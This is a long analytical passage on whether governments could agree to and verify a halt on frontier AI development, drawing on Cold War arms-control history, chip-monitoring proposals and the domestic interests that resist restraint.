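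It is unclear whether Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating, but American intelligence had given them reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about chemical and biological weapons, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether the American deceivers had been "a little too clever".

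Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, their book says the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported the book's claim that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained, dating from 1986 to 1992, contain no mention of it, and Soviet intelligence never found a place in America where the supposed work was going on.

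According to The New York Review of Books, Soviet scientists heard that the Americans would use the Biological Weapons Convention as cover to continue their own weapons program. Ken Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had been victims of their own gullibility, and that the most senior officials must have known the truth. The officials may have told a convenient story that some of the scientists came to believe.

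On either account, the promise failed. If Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating, they were like a government whose confidence in its rival is below the threshold, and a treaty without inspections gave them no reason to raise it. If they didn't believe it, they saw a chance to be the only power with a modern biological arsenal, and the treaty gave them cover. The United States also gave up real capability to back its renunciation, destroying its stockpile in 1971 and 1972 and converting the facilities, but this did not stop the Soviet programme. Moscow could not be sure there was no second, hidden stockpile, and part of the American government had been hinting that there was.

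Western governments were slow to find out about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgment that intelligence on it in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". An interviewee told PBS that the popular view had been that the Russians wouldn't develop such weapons because the Americans had given them up as useless. A government that has just accepted an argument can easily make the mistake of assuming that everyone else has accepted it too.

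In October 1989 the director of one of the main facilities in a secret Soviet weapons programme defected to Britain and described it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times to close it. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, yet he repeatedly denied its existence to President Bush, Margaret Thatcher and the American Secretary of State. In the same years he made large cuts to nuclear and conventional arms, which Kydd later treated as a model of successful reassurance. Such cuts are stronger evidence about the weapons a state gives up than about those it keeps.

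Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but it was still running that September, when Russia agreed to give Britain and the United States access to its military biological sites. Talks on how to arrange that access collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

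### What inspectors could check in AI

Inspection could raise a government's confidence in its rival, and the trust threshold shows roughly how good the inspectors would have to be. Suppose that a government sees only a 20 per cent chance that its rival will keep to a halt. Inspectors would catch a cheating rival with probability d, and would never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, Bayes's rule raises the government's confidence to

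0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8(1 − d)).

With q at 15 per cent, a government with C at 12 needs 50 per cent confidence, so the inspectors would have to catch at least three cheats in four. At C = 10 they would have to catch about 94 per cent, and at C = 15 the government would halt without any inspectors. The calculation understates the value of inspection, because a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. A government that fears AI more can accept less reliable inspection, so an adviser who can't improve the inspectors can still help by persuading the government of the danger.

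Inspectors have more to look for with AI than they did with biology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, propose one led by the United States and China. Their proposal would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is strict. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

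Inspectors could enforce these limits because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few manufacturers. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At these sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

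A rough calculation shows why finding the chips matters so much. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a group of 16 would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A hundred such groups would need about a week, if engineers could make them work together, and the chips would cost some $50 million, a small sum for a government. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Inspectors who took a year to find a hidden programme might therefore find it too late.

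Even perfect tracking of chips would leave gaps, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so models trained at the limit would improve every year that research continued. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so the danger could grow even if every party obeyed the limit. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting some research as well, as governments already do with nuclear and chemical weapons. But research is much harder to detect than a data centre. A small team working on a better training method may need little equipment and would have good reason to disguise the work, as the Soviet Biopreparat programme did when it presented its biological weapons work as civilian research.

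Scher and colleagues believe their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that new methods of building AI, the spread of chips, and new suppliers could each make reliable monitoring impossible. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, likewise expect that governments can see much of each other's AI projects today, because the most advanced training needs so many chips, but that this could change. Their unanswered research questions include which computers governments would need to monitor during a halt and how governments could ensure that the computers they knew about were not being used to violate it.

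The evidence most likely to frighten both governments will come from systems more capable than today's, but by then inspectors may be less able to monitor AI development than they are now.

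## Agencies and industries that keep programmes going

A leader who has decided to halt and trusts the rival to do the same still has to get the armed services, laboratories and companies at home to stop. The two-state game left this out by treating each government as one person making one choice. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that most writing about foreign policy makes the same simplification. He describes the real maker of policy as a "conglomerate of large organizations and political actors", whose actions come partly from organisational routines and partly from bargaining among officials who want different things.

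### Budgets, careers and routines

Allison's best example is the US Air Force. He found it predictable that the service would keep asking for new manned bombers, because its officers trained as pilots, worked with other pilots and won promotion through years of service, and it had supporters in Congress. Officers also watched the Air Force's share of defence spending. When President Kennedy's first budget raised the service's funding by about 4 per cent but reduced its share of the total, its leaders protested loudly.

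Once a programme exists, more people come to depend on it. Engineers have skills that are worth less elsewhere, and suppliers have contracts. Legislators have a reason to vote for a programme with a factory in their district, whatever its purpose, and a contractor can win more votes by spreading its suppliers across many districts. Allison concludes that organisations don't drop a programme when its costs exceed its benefits, because their stake in it carries it "quite beyond the loss point". His rule for forecasting is that a government will do tomorrow roughly what its organisations are doing today. The exception is a major crisis, when failure is undeniable and outsiders can replace the people who resist change.

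A leader's order may not be enough to change what an agency does. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy told the Navy to move its blockade line closer to Cuba, so that Soviet leaders would have more time to think before their ships reached it. According to published accounts, the Navy objected and then obeyed. Allison inferred from the time and place of the first boarding that the destroyer had probably been on the original line, 500 miles out. He admits that what happened isn't entirely clear, but if he is right, the Navy disregarded a presidential order in a crisis that Kennedy was managing personally.

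Organisations also decide which options a leader sees. During the Cuban missile crisis, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to consider a small air strike on the missiles alone. Air Force planners replied that the missiles were mobile, so only extensive bombing would work. In the second week, civilian experts checked and found that moving the missiles took six days, and the small strike became an option again. An AI adviser could be very good at this kind of checking if the service let it see the details.

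### Five bodies that must agree

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses "veto player" to mean any person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. A British government with a parliamentary majority is usually a single veto player, while an American president shares power with the two chambers of Congress. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart. It also becomes harder as each one becomes more united, because a united party or chamber has no faction that might accept a compromise.

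Tsebelis uses "veto player" for actors with formal power to block a change. A ministry or a military service often has no such power, but it can delay, leak and appeal to its allies in the legislature, so it may be a veto player in practice.

Suppose that a halt needs the agreement of five bodies, such as the president, the Senate, the defence department, the intelligence agencies and the companies that own the data centres. Each is 70 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is

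0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The first section also gave 17 per cent as the chance of an argument getting past five points, one of which was compliance by the state's own organisations. If that point is really five separate bodies, the chance of getting past all nine falls to 4 per cent.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, the leader is one of the five and is also 70 per cent likely to agree.

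| How the decision works | Chance of a halt |
|---|---|
| All five must agree, independently | 17% |
| The leader can overrule one objector | 46% |
| The leader can overrule everyone | 70% |
| The five reach a common view half the time, and otherwise decide independently | 43% |
| The five always reach a common view | 70% |

Persuasion is much simpler when one leader can overrule everyone else, because only that leader has to be persuaded. But the same leader, or the next one, can restart a programme as easily as it was stopped.

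The five bodies' views could be correlated. A frightening accident would push them all the same way, and a shared intelligence report might too. They would also tend to agree if they all took advice from the same trusted AI, whether or not the advice was good.

Correlation between the bodies' decisions can also make a halt less likely. A halt burdens someone, and a plan that spares the defence department may shift more of the burden to the companies. Each of the five bodies might accept seven plans in ten without any plan satisfying all five, because each new version is unacceptable to a different one.

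### The scientists behind India's test

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. Sagan argues that if India's programme had been a response to the Chinese threat, New Delhi would have either rushed to build a bomb or made a serious effort to get a nuclear guarantee from another power. It did neither, and Indian officials spent years disagreeing about what to do.

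Indian Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of its estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for one. He claimed that India could build one in 18 months and that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating the bomb material. Shastri rebuked legislators who quoted Bhabha's estimate, but he agreed to a secret project that would put India within six months of being able to set off a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

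Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives under any name and ordered the preparations stopped. He was the kind of agency head that a campaign for restraint would have wanted, but he died in 1971, and the scientists who wanted a test were still there. They lobbied the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and allied with the defence laboratories, which could make the explosive lenses the device needed.

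Indira Gandhi asked no questions at the secret meetings in early 1974 and never explained why she approved India's nuclear test. Nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would affect their war plans. The Defence Minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion in May, and the Foreign Minister had 48 hours' notice. Even someone who could prove that the bomb would not deter China would have struggled to find a minister involved in the decision.

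Sagan suspects that Gandhi was thinking of domestic politics when she approved India's 1974 nuclear test. India was in recession, there had been riots, and her government was breaking a railway strike. Her public support rose by a third in the month after the test. She later denied that such concerns had influenced her, and Sagan accepts that his evidence does not prove otherwise. But India did not follow the test with a systematic weapons programme, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately cut off nuclear assistance. That looks more like a hasty decision than a plan to deter China.

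### Multiple warheads

Domestic interests can also take over a programme that began for a good military reason. In the 1960s the United States developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The main public argument for them was that each missile would then carry more warheads than Soviet missile defences could stop. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and some American analysts thought that another system, near Tallinn in Estonia, could also shoot down missiles.

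This argument weakened before the missiles were in place. By the end of the 1960s, most analysts had concluded that the Tallinn system was designed to shoot down aircraft. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. The Air Force put its first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into service that June. In May 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites, which could not have stopped a large attack even by single-warhead missiles. The United States still deployed all 550 planned Minuteman IIIs by 1975, and it fitted 31 submarines with the Poseidon missile, which typically carried about ten warheads.

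Ted Greenwood's history *Making the MIRV* (1975) shows that the programme had many different supporters. Air Force planners wanted to hit more targets, and the Navy wanted a better missile for its submarines. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense until 1968, could use MIRVs to refuse requests for more missiles, since each missile could hit more targets. All of them could cite missile defence to justify MIRVs, and when that argument weakened they still had their own reasons.

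Inertia is only part of the explanation. Extra warheads were also insurance in case the treaty collapsed. In 1970 the two governments discussed a ban on MIRVs, but the Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, the Soviets would have left testing unrestricted, and neither accepted the other's terms. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973, on larger missiles, and American officials came to fear that these could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about what a world with MIRVs would be like.

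### What cities did with good evidence

Historical cases like these can be explained in more than one way. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) measured inertia more directly, though on a much smaller matter. It followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. Each trial tested a small change to official letters or emails, such as simpler wording on a notice about an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the changes, the lawyers had approved them, and the team had reported the results to the city's leaders.

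The cities adopted only 27 per cent of the tested changes. They adopted 30 per cent of those with a clear positive effect and 25 per cent of those that seemed to make things worse, a difference that could easily be chance. They adopted 38 per cent of the changes in the top third by effect size and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but with so few trials this difference could also be chance.

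The strongest predictor of adoption was whether the city had already been sending the letter. Where the trial altered an existing letter or email, the city adopted the change 67 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent where the trial introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to organisational inertia, because a department that already sends a letter has only to change the words. Cost doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was similar for online messages that cost almost nothing to send. Ignorance of the results does not explain it either, since staff remembered the result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered it.

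The researchers also asked city employees and policymakers what would help them adopt successful changes. Respondents said that priority from decision-makers would help most, and that stronger evidence and simple reminders would help least. DellaVigna and colleagues then re-examined data from Brazil, where mayors had heard evidence about tax letters. The evidence seems to have had more effect in towns already sending some kind of letter, though the researchers note that another model could explain this.

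These results favour modest AI policies. AI companies already test their models before release, so a government could build on this routine to require stricter tests. A halt would need inspectors, chip registers and powers that no government has yet, and officials would have to create them while ending work already under way.

### The interests behind AI

Congress had to approve money for MIRVs every year, so it could have stopped them by not approving it. Most AI development in the United States does not need such a vote. Altiorem's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a summary of a paper from the research institute Chatham House, reports that the largest cloud companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and might spend $700 billion in 2026. It also cites a Deutsche Bank estimate that the major AI companies will be about $800 billion short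 of money by 2028.

Data centres could stay in use during a halt on training, because companies could go on running the models they have. But investors have paid for growth, and many expect it to come from better models. A government that ordered a halt would face opposition from shareholders, lenders, chip makers and builders as well as the laboratories.

Technology companies also help to shape the reasons that officials give for racing. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, describes technology firms as power brokers in the contest between the United States and China. One of the four makes much of the same case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of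 dollars in government funding to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Military suppliers made a similar argument. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Defense Department's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, a data analysis company, received contracts worth up to $10 billion.

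Companies have also cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a Californian bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website opposing the bill on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI. Several of the president's advisers come from the same companies. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

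None of this proves that lobbying produced the policy. Transformer acknowledges that some of these people believe what they say. They also disagree with one another. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided". Each said its policy would help America stay ahead. Transformer also has its own interests. It discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article lists among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's approach.

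Even if an adviser refuted one argument about China, the contracts and investments would remain, and the companies could find another argument, as supporters of MIRVs did. Officials would also hear the companies' side from people they had worked with.

The agencies and companies that would resist a halt may be weaker in China than in the United States. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese ministries and companies lobby less openly than American ones, so outsiders may be missing some of the opposition.

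### Companies that asked to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed. A few days earlier, according to NDTV, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

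This is evidence against the idea that AI companies always push for speed, because both executives run businesses that would profit from it. But the only new step either promised was to admit the evaluators. On the rest they seem to be in the assurance game, willing to slow down if their competitors do. Not all of their competitors are willing to do the same. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

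Organisations can also make restraint last. Besides the diplomats whose careers depend on the NPT, Sagan cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors discourage a state's nuclear agencies from doing unauthorised work, and the private groups that campaign around the treaty. Businesses can support restraint too. Sagan credits the end of the Argentine and Brazilian nuclear programmes partly to new civilian governments whose supporters included banks and exporters. These groups wanted access to foreign markets and had no use for expensive projects that mainly served the military and the atomic industry. Banks and insurers that feared the cost of an AI accident might similarly support restraint.

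The success of people who argue for restraint in one country also depends on what other governments do. Sagan notes that supporters of the bomb in non-nuclear states could answer their opponents by pointing to the great powers' own reliance on nuclear weapons. The same seems to be happening with AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new American AI plan, with its talk of a race for dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

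If advocates did get a halt written into law, having several veto players would then help them. Five bodies would have to agree to lift the halt, and if each was 70 per cent likely to want to, the chance that all five would is again only 17 per cent. The law would give much less protection against a secret programme like the Soviet biological one, because the people running it would not ask the other bodies to agree.

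## Scientists' warnings that did not stop weapons programmes

In four well-known cases between 1944 and 1961, nuclear scientists tried what supporters of AI persuasion propose. They understood a dangerous technology better than anyone in government, could reach leaders or people close to them, and argued for restraint, but the governments went ahead anyway.

An argument can fail at several points on its way to becoming policy, and the first three matter most here. The warning may not reach the leader intact, the leader may disbelieve it, or the leader may believe it and still think something else outweighs it. Better access can get a warning heard, and better evidence can overcome disbelief. Persuading a leader who already believes the warning requires a different argument, one that addresses whatever the leader thinks outweighs the danger.

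### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr fled the German occupation in 1943 and joined the British and American scientists building the atomic bomb. He did not ask them to stop, but he expected other countries to learn how to build one. He wanted Britain and the United States to discuss its control with the Soviet Union before it was ready, while the three were still allies. In a 1950 open letter, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled telling both governments that "early consultations" could create the confidence needed to cooperate on much else. In his memorandum of 3 July 1944, he warned that, without an agreement on control, a lasting danger to everyone might outweigh any temporary advantage.

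Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), which he sent afterwards, starts with the size and success of the bomb project and leaves the political danger until last. Roosevelt gave him a friendlier hearing in late August. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and signed a short note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* rejects the suggestion "that the world should be informed", commits the two countries to go on working together after the war for military and commercial purposes, and orders enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaks nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

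The suspicion of Bohr had little basis. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, discussed him with Roosevelt a few days later. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Bohr had turned down an invitation to Russia. The next day Bush and General Groves, who ran the bomb project, agreed that there was little danger of Bohr being indiscreet, according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). Still, anyone who recommends confiding in a rival invites questions about their loyalty, and so would an AI that gave the same advice.

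Churchill comes closest to not having heard the warning. He had met Bohr, but the note rejects a plan to inform the world, whereas Bohr had proposed consulting one ally about control. Roosevelt is harder to classify. He listened, seemed sympathetic and then signed the note without explaining why. The note suggests that he valued the partnership with Britain and the secrecy around it, but it does not address Bohr's point that the secret would not last.

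### The Franck Report

In June 1945, when the atomic bomb was nearly ready, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Their chairman was James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the group included Leo Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to get the project started. The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) argues that the bomb could not remain an American secret "for more than a few years", because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. It predicts that without effective international control, an arms race would certainly follow once the United States revealed the weapon. Franck and his colleagues thought that dropping the bomb on a Japanese city without warning would make such control much harder to negotiate, and they wanted the United States to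 demonstrate it first in an uninhabited area.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, but it is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it. A panel of four physicists considered the question of a demonstration for the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. The panel replied in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton) that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The Interim Committee kept to its earlier view on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Franck Report became public early in 1946, after officials had removed some passages.

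The panel leaned towards colleagues who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, and who believed that using the bomb would both save American lives and improve international prospects. Compton and the other members did not believe that a demonstration could work, and they thought that ending the war quickly outweighed the other considerations. Stimson and Truman probably never heard the opposing argument, because only the panel's answer to it reached them.

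Franck's committee also wrote that it did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, and Compton's panel denied having any special competence in political or military problems. These disclaimers were honest, but they made it easy for officials to treat the warning as outside the scientists' field. Franck's forecast proved accurate when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years later.

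### The hydrogen bomb

President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, responded with a memorandum that put the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", on its agenda. The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight committee members met on 29 and 30 October, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the bomb.

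In October 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave a determined effort to build a hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. It warned that once engineers had learned to ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more. Six members wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

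The majority answered the fear that the Russians would build a hydrogen bomb anyway. It argued that American work on the weapon would not deter them, and that if they ever used one, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs. In terms of the two-state game, this was an argument that L, the loss a state suffers when its rival wins, would be small, because atomic bombs could do the same job. The point was shrewd, because stressing only the horror of the weapon would also have increased the fear of a Soviet monopoly.

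Truman's other advisers did not accept the scientists' warning. The Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. Its memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), lists among the agreed premises that the Russians could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States would have to act vigorously and at once to be reasonably sure of keeping level. It also says that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area America could destroy by 1956. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, thought the programme would add nothing to American strength. Gordon Dean, one of the two dissenters, feared that renouncing the weapon would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". He and Strauss, the other dissenter, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls first, and to go ahead if that failed.

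On 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that this and other military considerations "decisively outweigh" the social, psychological and moral objections. They added that an American decision not to develop the bomb would not prevent others from doing so.

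Both the Joint Chiefs and the majority of Oppenheimer's advisory committee doubted that America's decision on the hydrogen bomb would determine what the Soviet Union did. They disagreed about how dangerous it would be to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb with only atomic bombs. The scientists could calculate areas of destruction, but the danger also depended on deterrence and war, and a president would naturally trust his generals on those subjects.

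Strauss wrote to Truman two days after the Chiefs. In a memorandum attached to his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he doubted that "a government of atheists" would give up the weapon on moral grounds. He thought that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation, and that if Washington later changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent. He added that the Russians might already be well ahead, since the principle had been known for years.

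He also attacked the scientists' record, noting that on 16 June 1945 the panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi had told the Secretary of War that thermonuclear reactions were among the most important subjects to study. He corrected the Commission's statement to Truman that the radioactivity from perhaps ten hydrogen bombs might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Later studies had put the number at many hundreds. Although the Commission had called this only a possibility, such a large revision in about two weeks can't have helped the case against the bomb.

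Truman appointed a committee of three to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal opposed building it, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson supported it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was undecided. According to an essay published by Oxford University Press, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' advice straight to the President without going through the other two. When the three saw Truman on 31 January 1950, he had already decided, and the meeting took seven minutes. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who was there, recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice.

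Supporters and opponents of the American hydrogen bomb programme both assumed that the Soviets might build such a bomb. Nobody had evidence that a Soviet weapon was close, and Truman asked whether the Russians were capable of building one. If that capability is enough to justify a programme, its opponents can win only by showing that the rival would fail or that its success would do little harm. The same standard applied to AI would justify racing against almost any country with enough chips and engineers.

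In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the Commission to continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. His instructions to Lilienthal were more cautious and asked whether the weapon was technically feasible (NonPro Archive, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023). The General Advisory Committee had said that only an actual test could settle that, so finding out was hard to separate from building the weapon. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

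Lilienthal's side may never have had much chance. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. Officials mostly believed the General Advisory Committee's warning but gave other considerations more weight. Even Strauss said that the arguments about mass destruction impressed him. But he and the Joint Chiefs did not believe the claim that America could safely come second.

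### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was worried by the late 1950s about the people whom radioactive fallout from tests would harm. In September 1958, when the Soviet Union was about to end a pause in testing, he took proposals to Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, including one to develop ways of checking weapons without full-scale tests. In an extract from his memoirs published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), Sakharov says he chose Kurchatov as "the only person who had any chance of influencing Khrushchev", the Soviet leader. Kurchatov basically agreed and put the case to Khrushchev, but Khrushchev refused and the tests resumed.

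The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing later that year. In July 1961 Khrushchev told his nuclear scientists that he had decided to resume testing. Sakharov was the only one who openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security. In his memoirs he says that he passed Khrushchev a note saying this, and that Khrushchev replied at length over dinner in front of the other guests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to people who understood it, and said that the Soviet Union had to act from strength.

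Sakharov got an unusually direct hearing, since Khrushchev himself read his argument and answered it. Khrushchev didn't dispute the technical claim, but replied that the decision was political and that Sakharov had no standing to judge it. In September, after the tests had begun, Khrushchev defended them to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, as a necessary response to Western threats. The summary of their talk in the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961) connects the tension to Berlin and the proposed German peace treaty.

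Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* quotes Khrushchev as saying on 9 September that his government had weighed "all the pros and cons" and resumed testing "with an aching heart". Taken literally, this suggests that he believed Sakharov's appeal but gave other considerations more weight. The statement was also propaganda, made while he was rejecting President Kennedy's proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere. On 26 July, weeks after the Kremlin meeting, he was still discussing an end to testing with Kennedy's disarmament envoy. He probably understood that resuming tests would harm the negotiations but cared more about looking strong over Berlin.

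After Khrushchev overruled him, Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb of a type he had helped to design, the most powerful ever exploded. A year later he failed to prevent another test, and he later wrote in his memoirs that he had put his face down on his desk and wept.

### Whether the other side would have held back

Leaders who ignored these warnings may have been right to do so if the rival would have gone ahead regardless. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb argued that the United States could persuade others to hold back only if it held back itself. Supporters replied that the Soviet Union would secretly start its own programme, and that by holding back the United States would be choosing to become a "second-class power", as *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts.

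Sakharov, who was working on the Soviet weapon at the time, later sided with the supporters on this point. Military Wiki's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that American scientists had been unfair to Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. He thought Stalin's government would have seen an American renunciation, even a temporary one, as a trick or stupidity, and would have tried to exploit it. Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. Sakharov was a junior scientist who did not know Stalin's thinking at first hand, but his account fits what happened two decades later, when America's renunciation of biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme.

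Sakharov's doubts count most strongly against the General Advisory Committee's majority, who hoped to provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war". They apply less to Fermi and Rabi's plan for a joint pledge. A pledge to stop short of testing would have needed little trust, since the United States expected to detect a Soviet test. But by the time it detected one, the Soviet Union would have had a working design and a head start. Stalin might have refused the pledge, or signed it and prepared in secret, but his response is unknown because Truman announced the American programme without making the offer.

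The committee's case did not depend entirely on reciprocity, either. Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the overruled committee had been basically correct. If the atomic stockpile was enough to deter an attack, the United States could have waited safely even while the Soviet Union went ahead. An adviser arguing for a halt to AI would need an equivalent of that stockpile, such as a nuclear deterrent that a rival's superintelligence could not disable. Without one, the case against racing depends much more on what the rival does.

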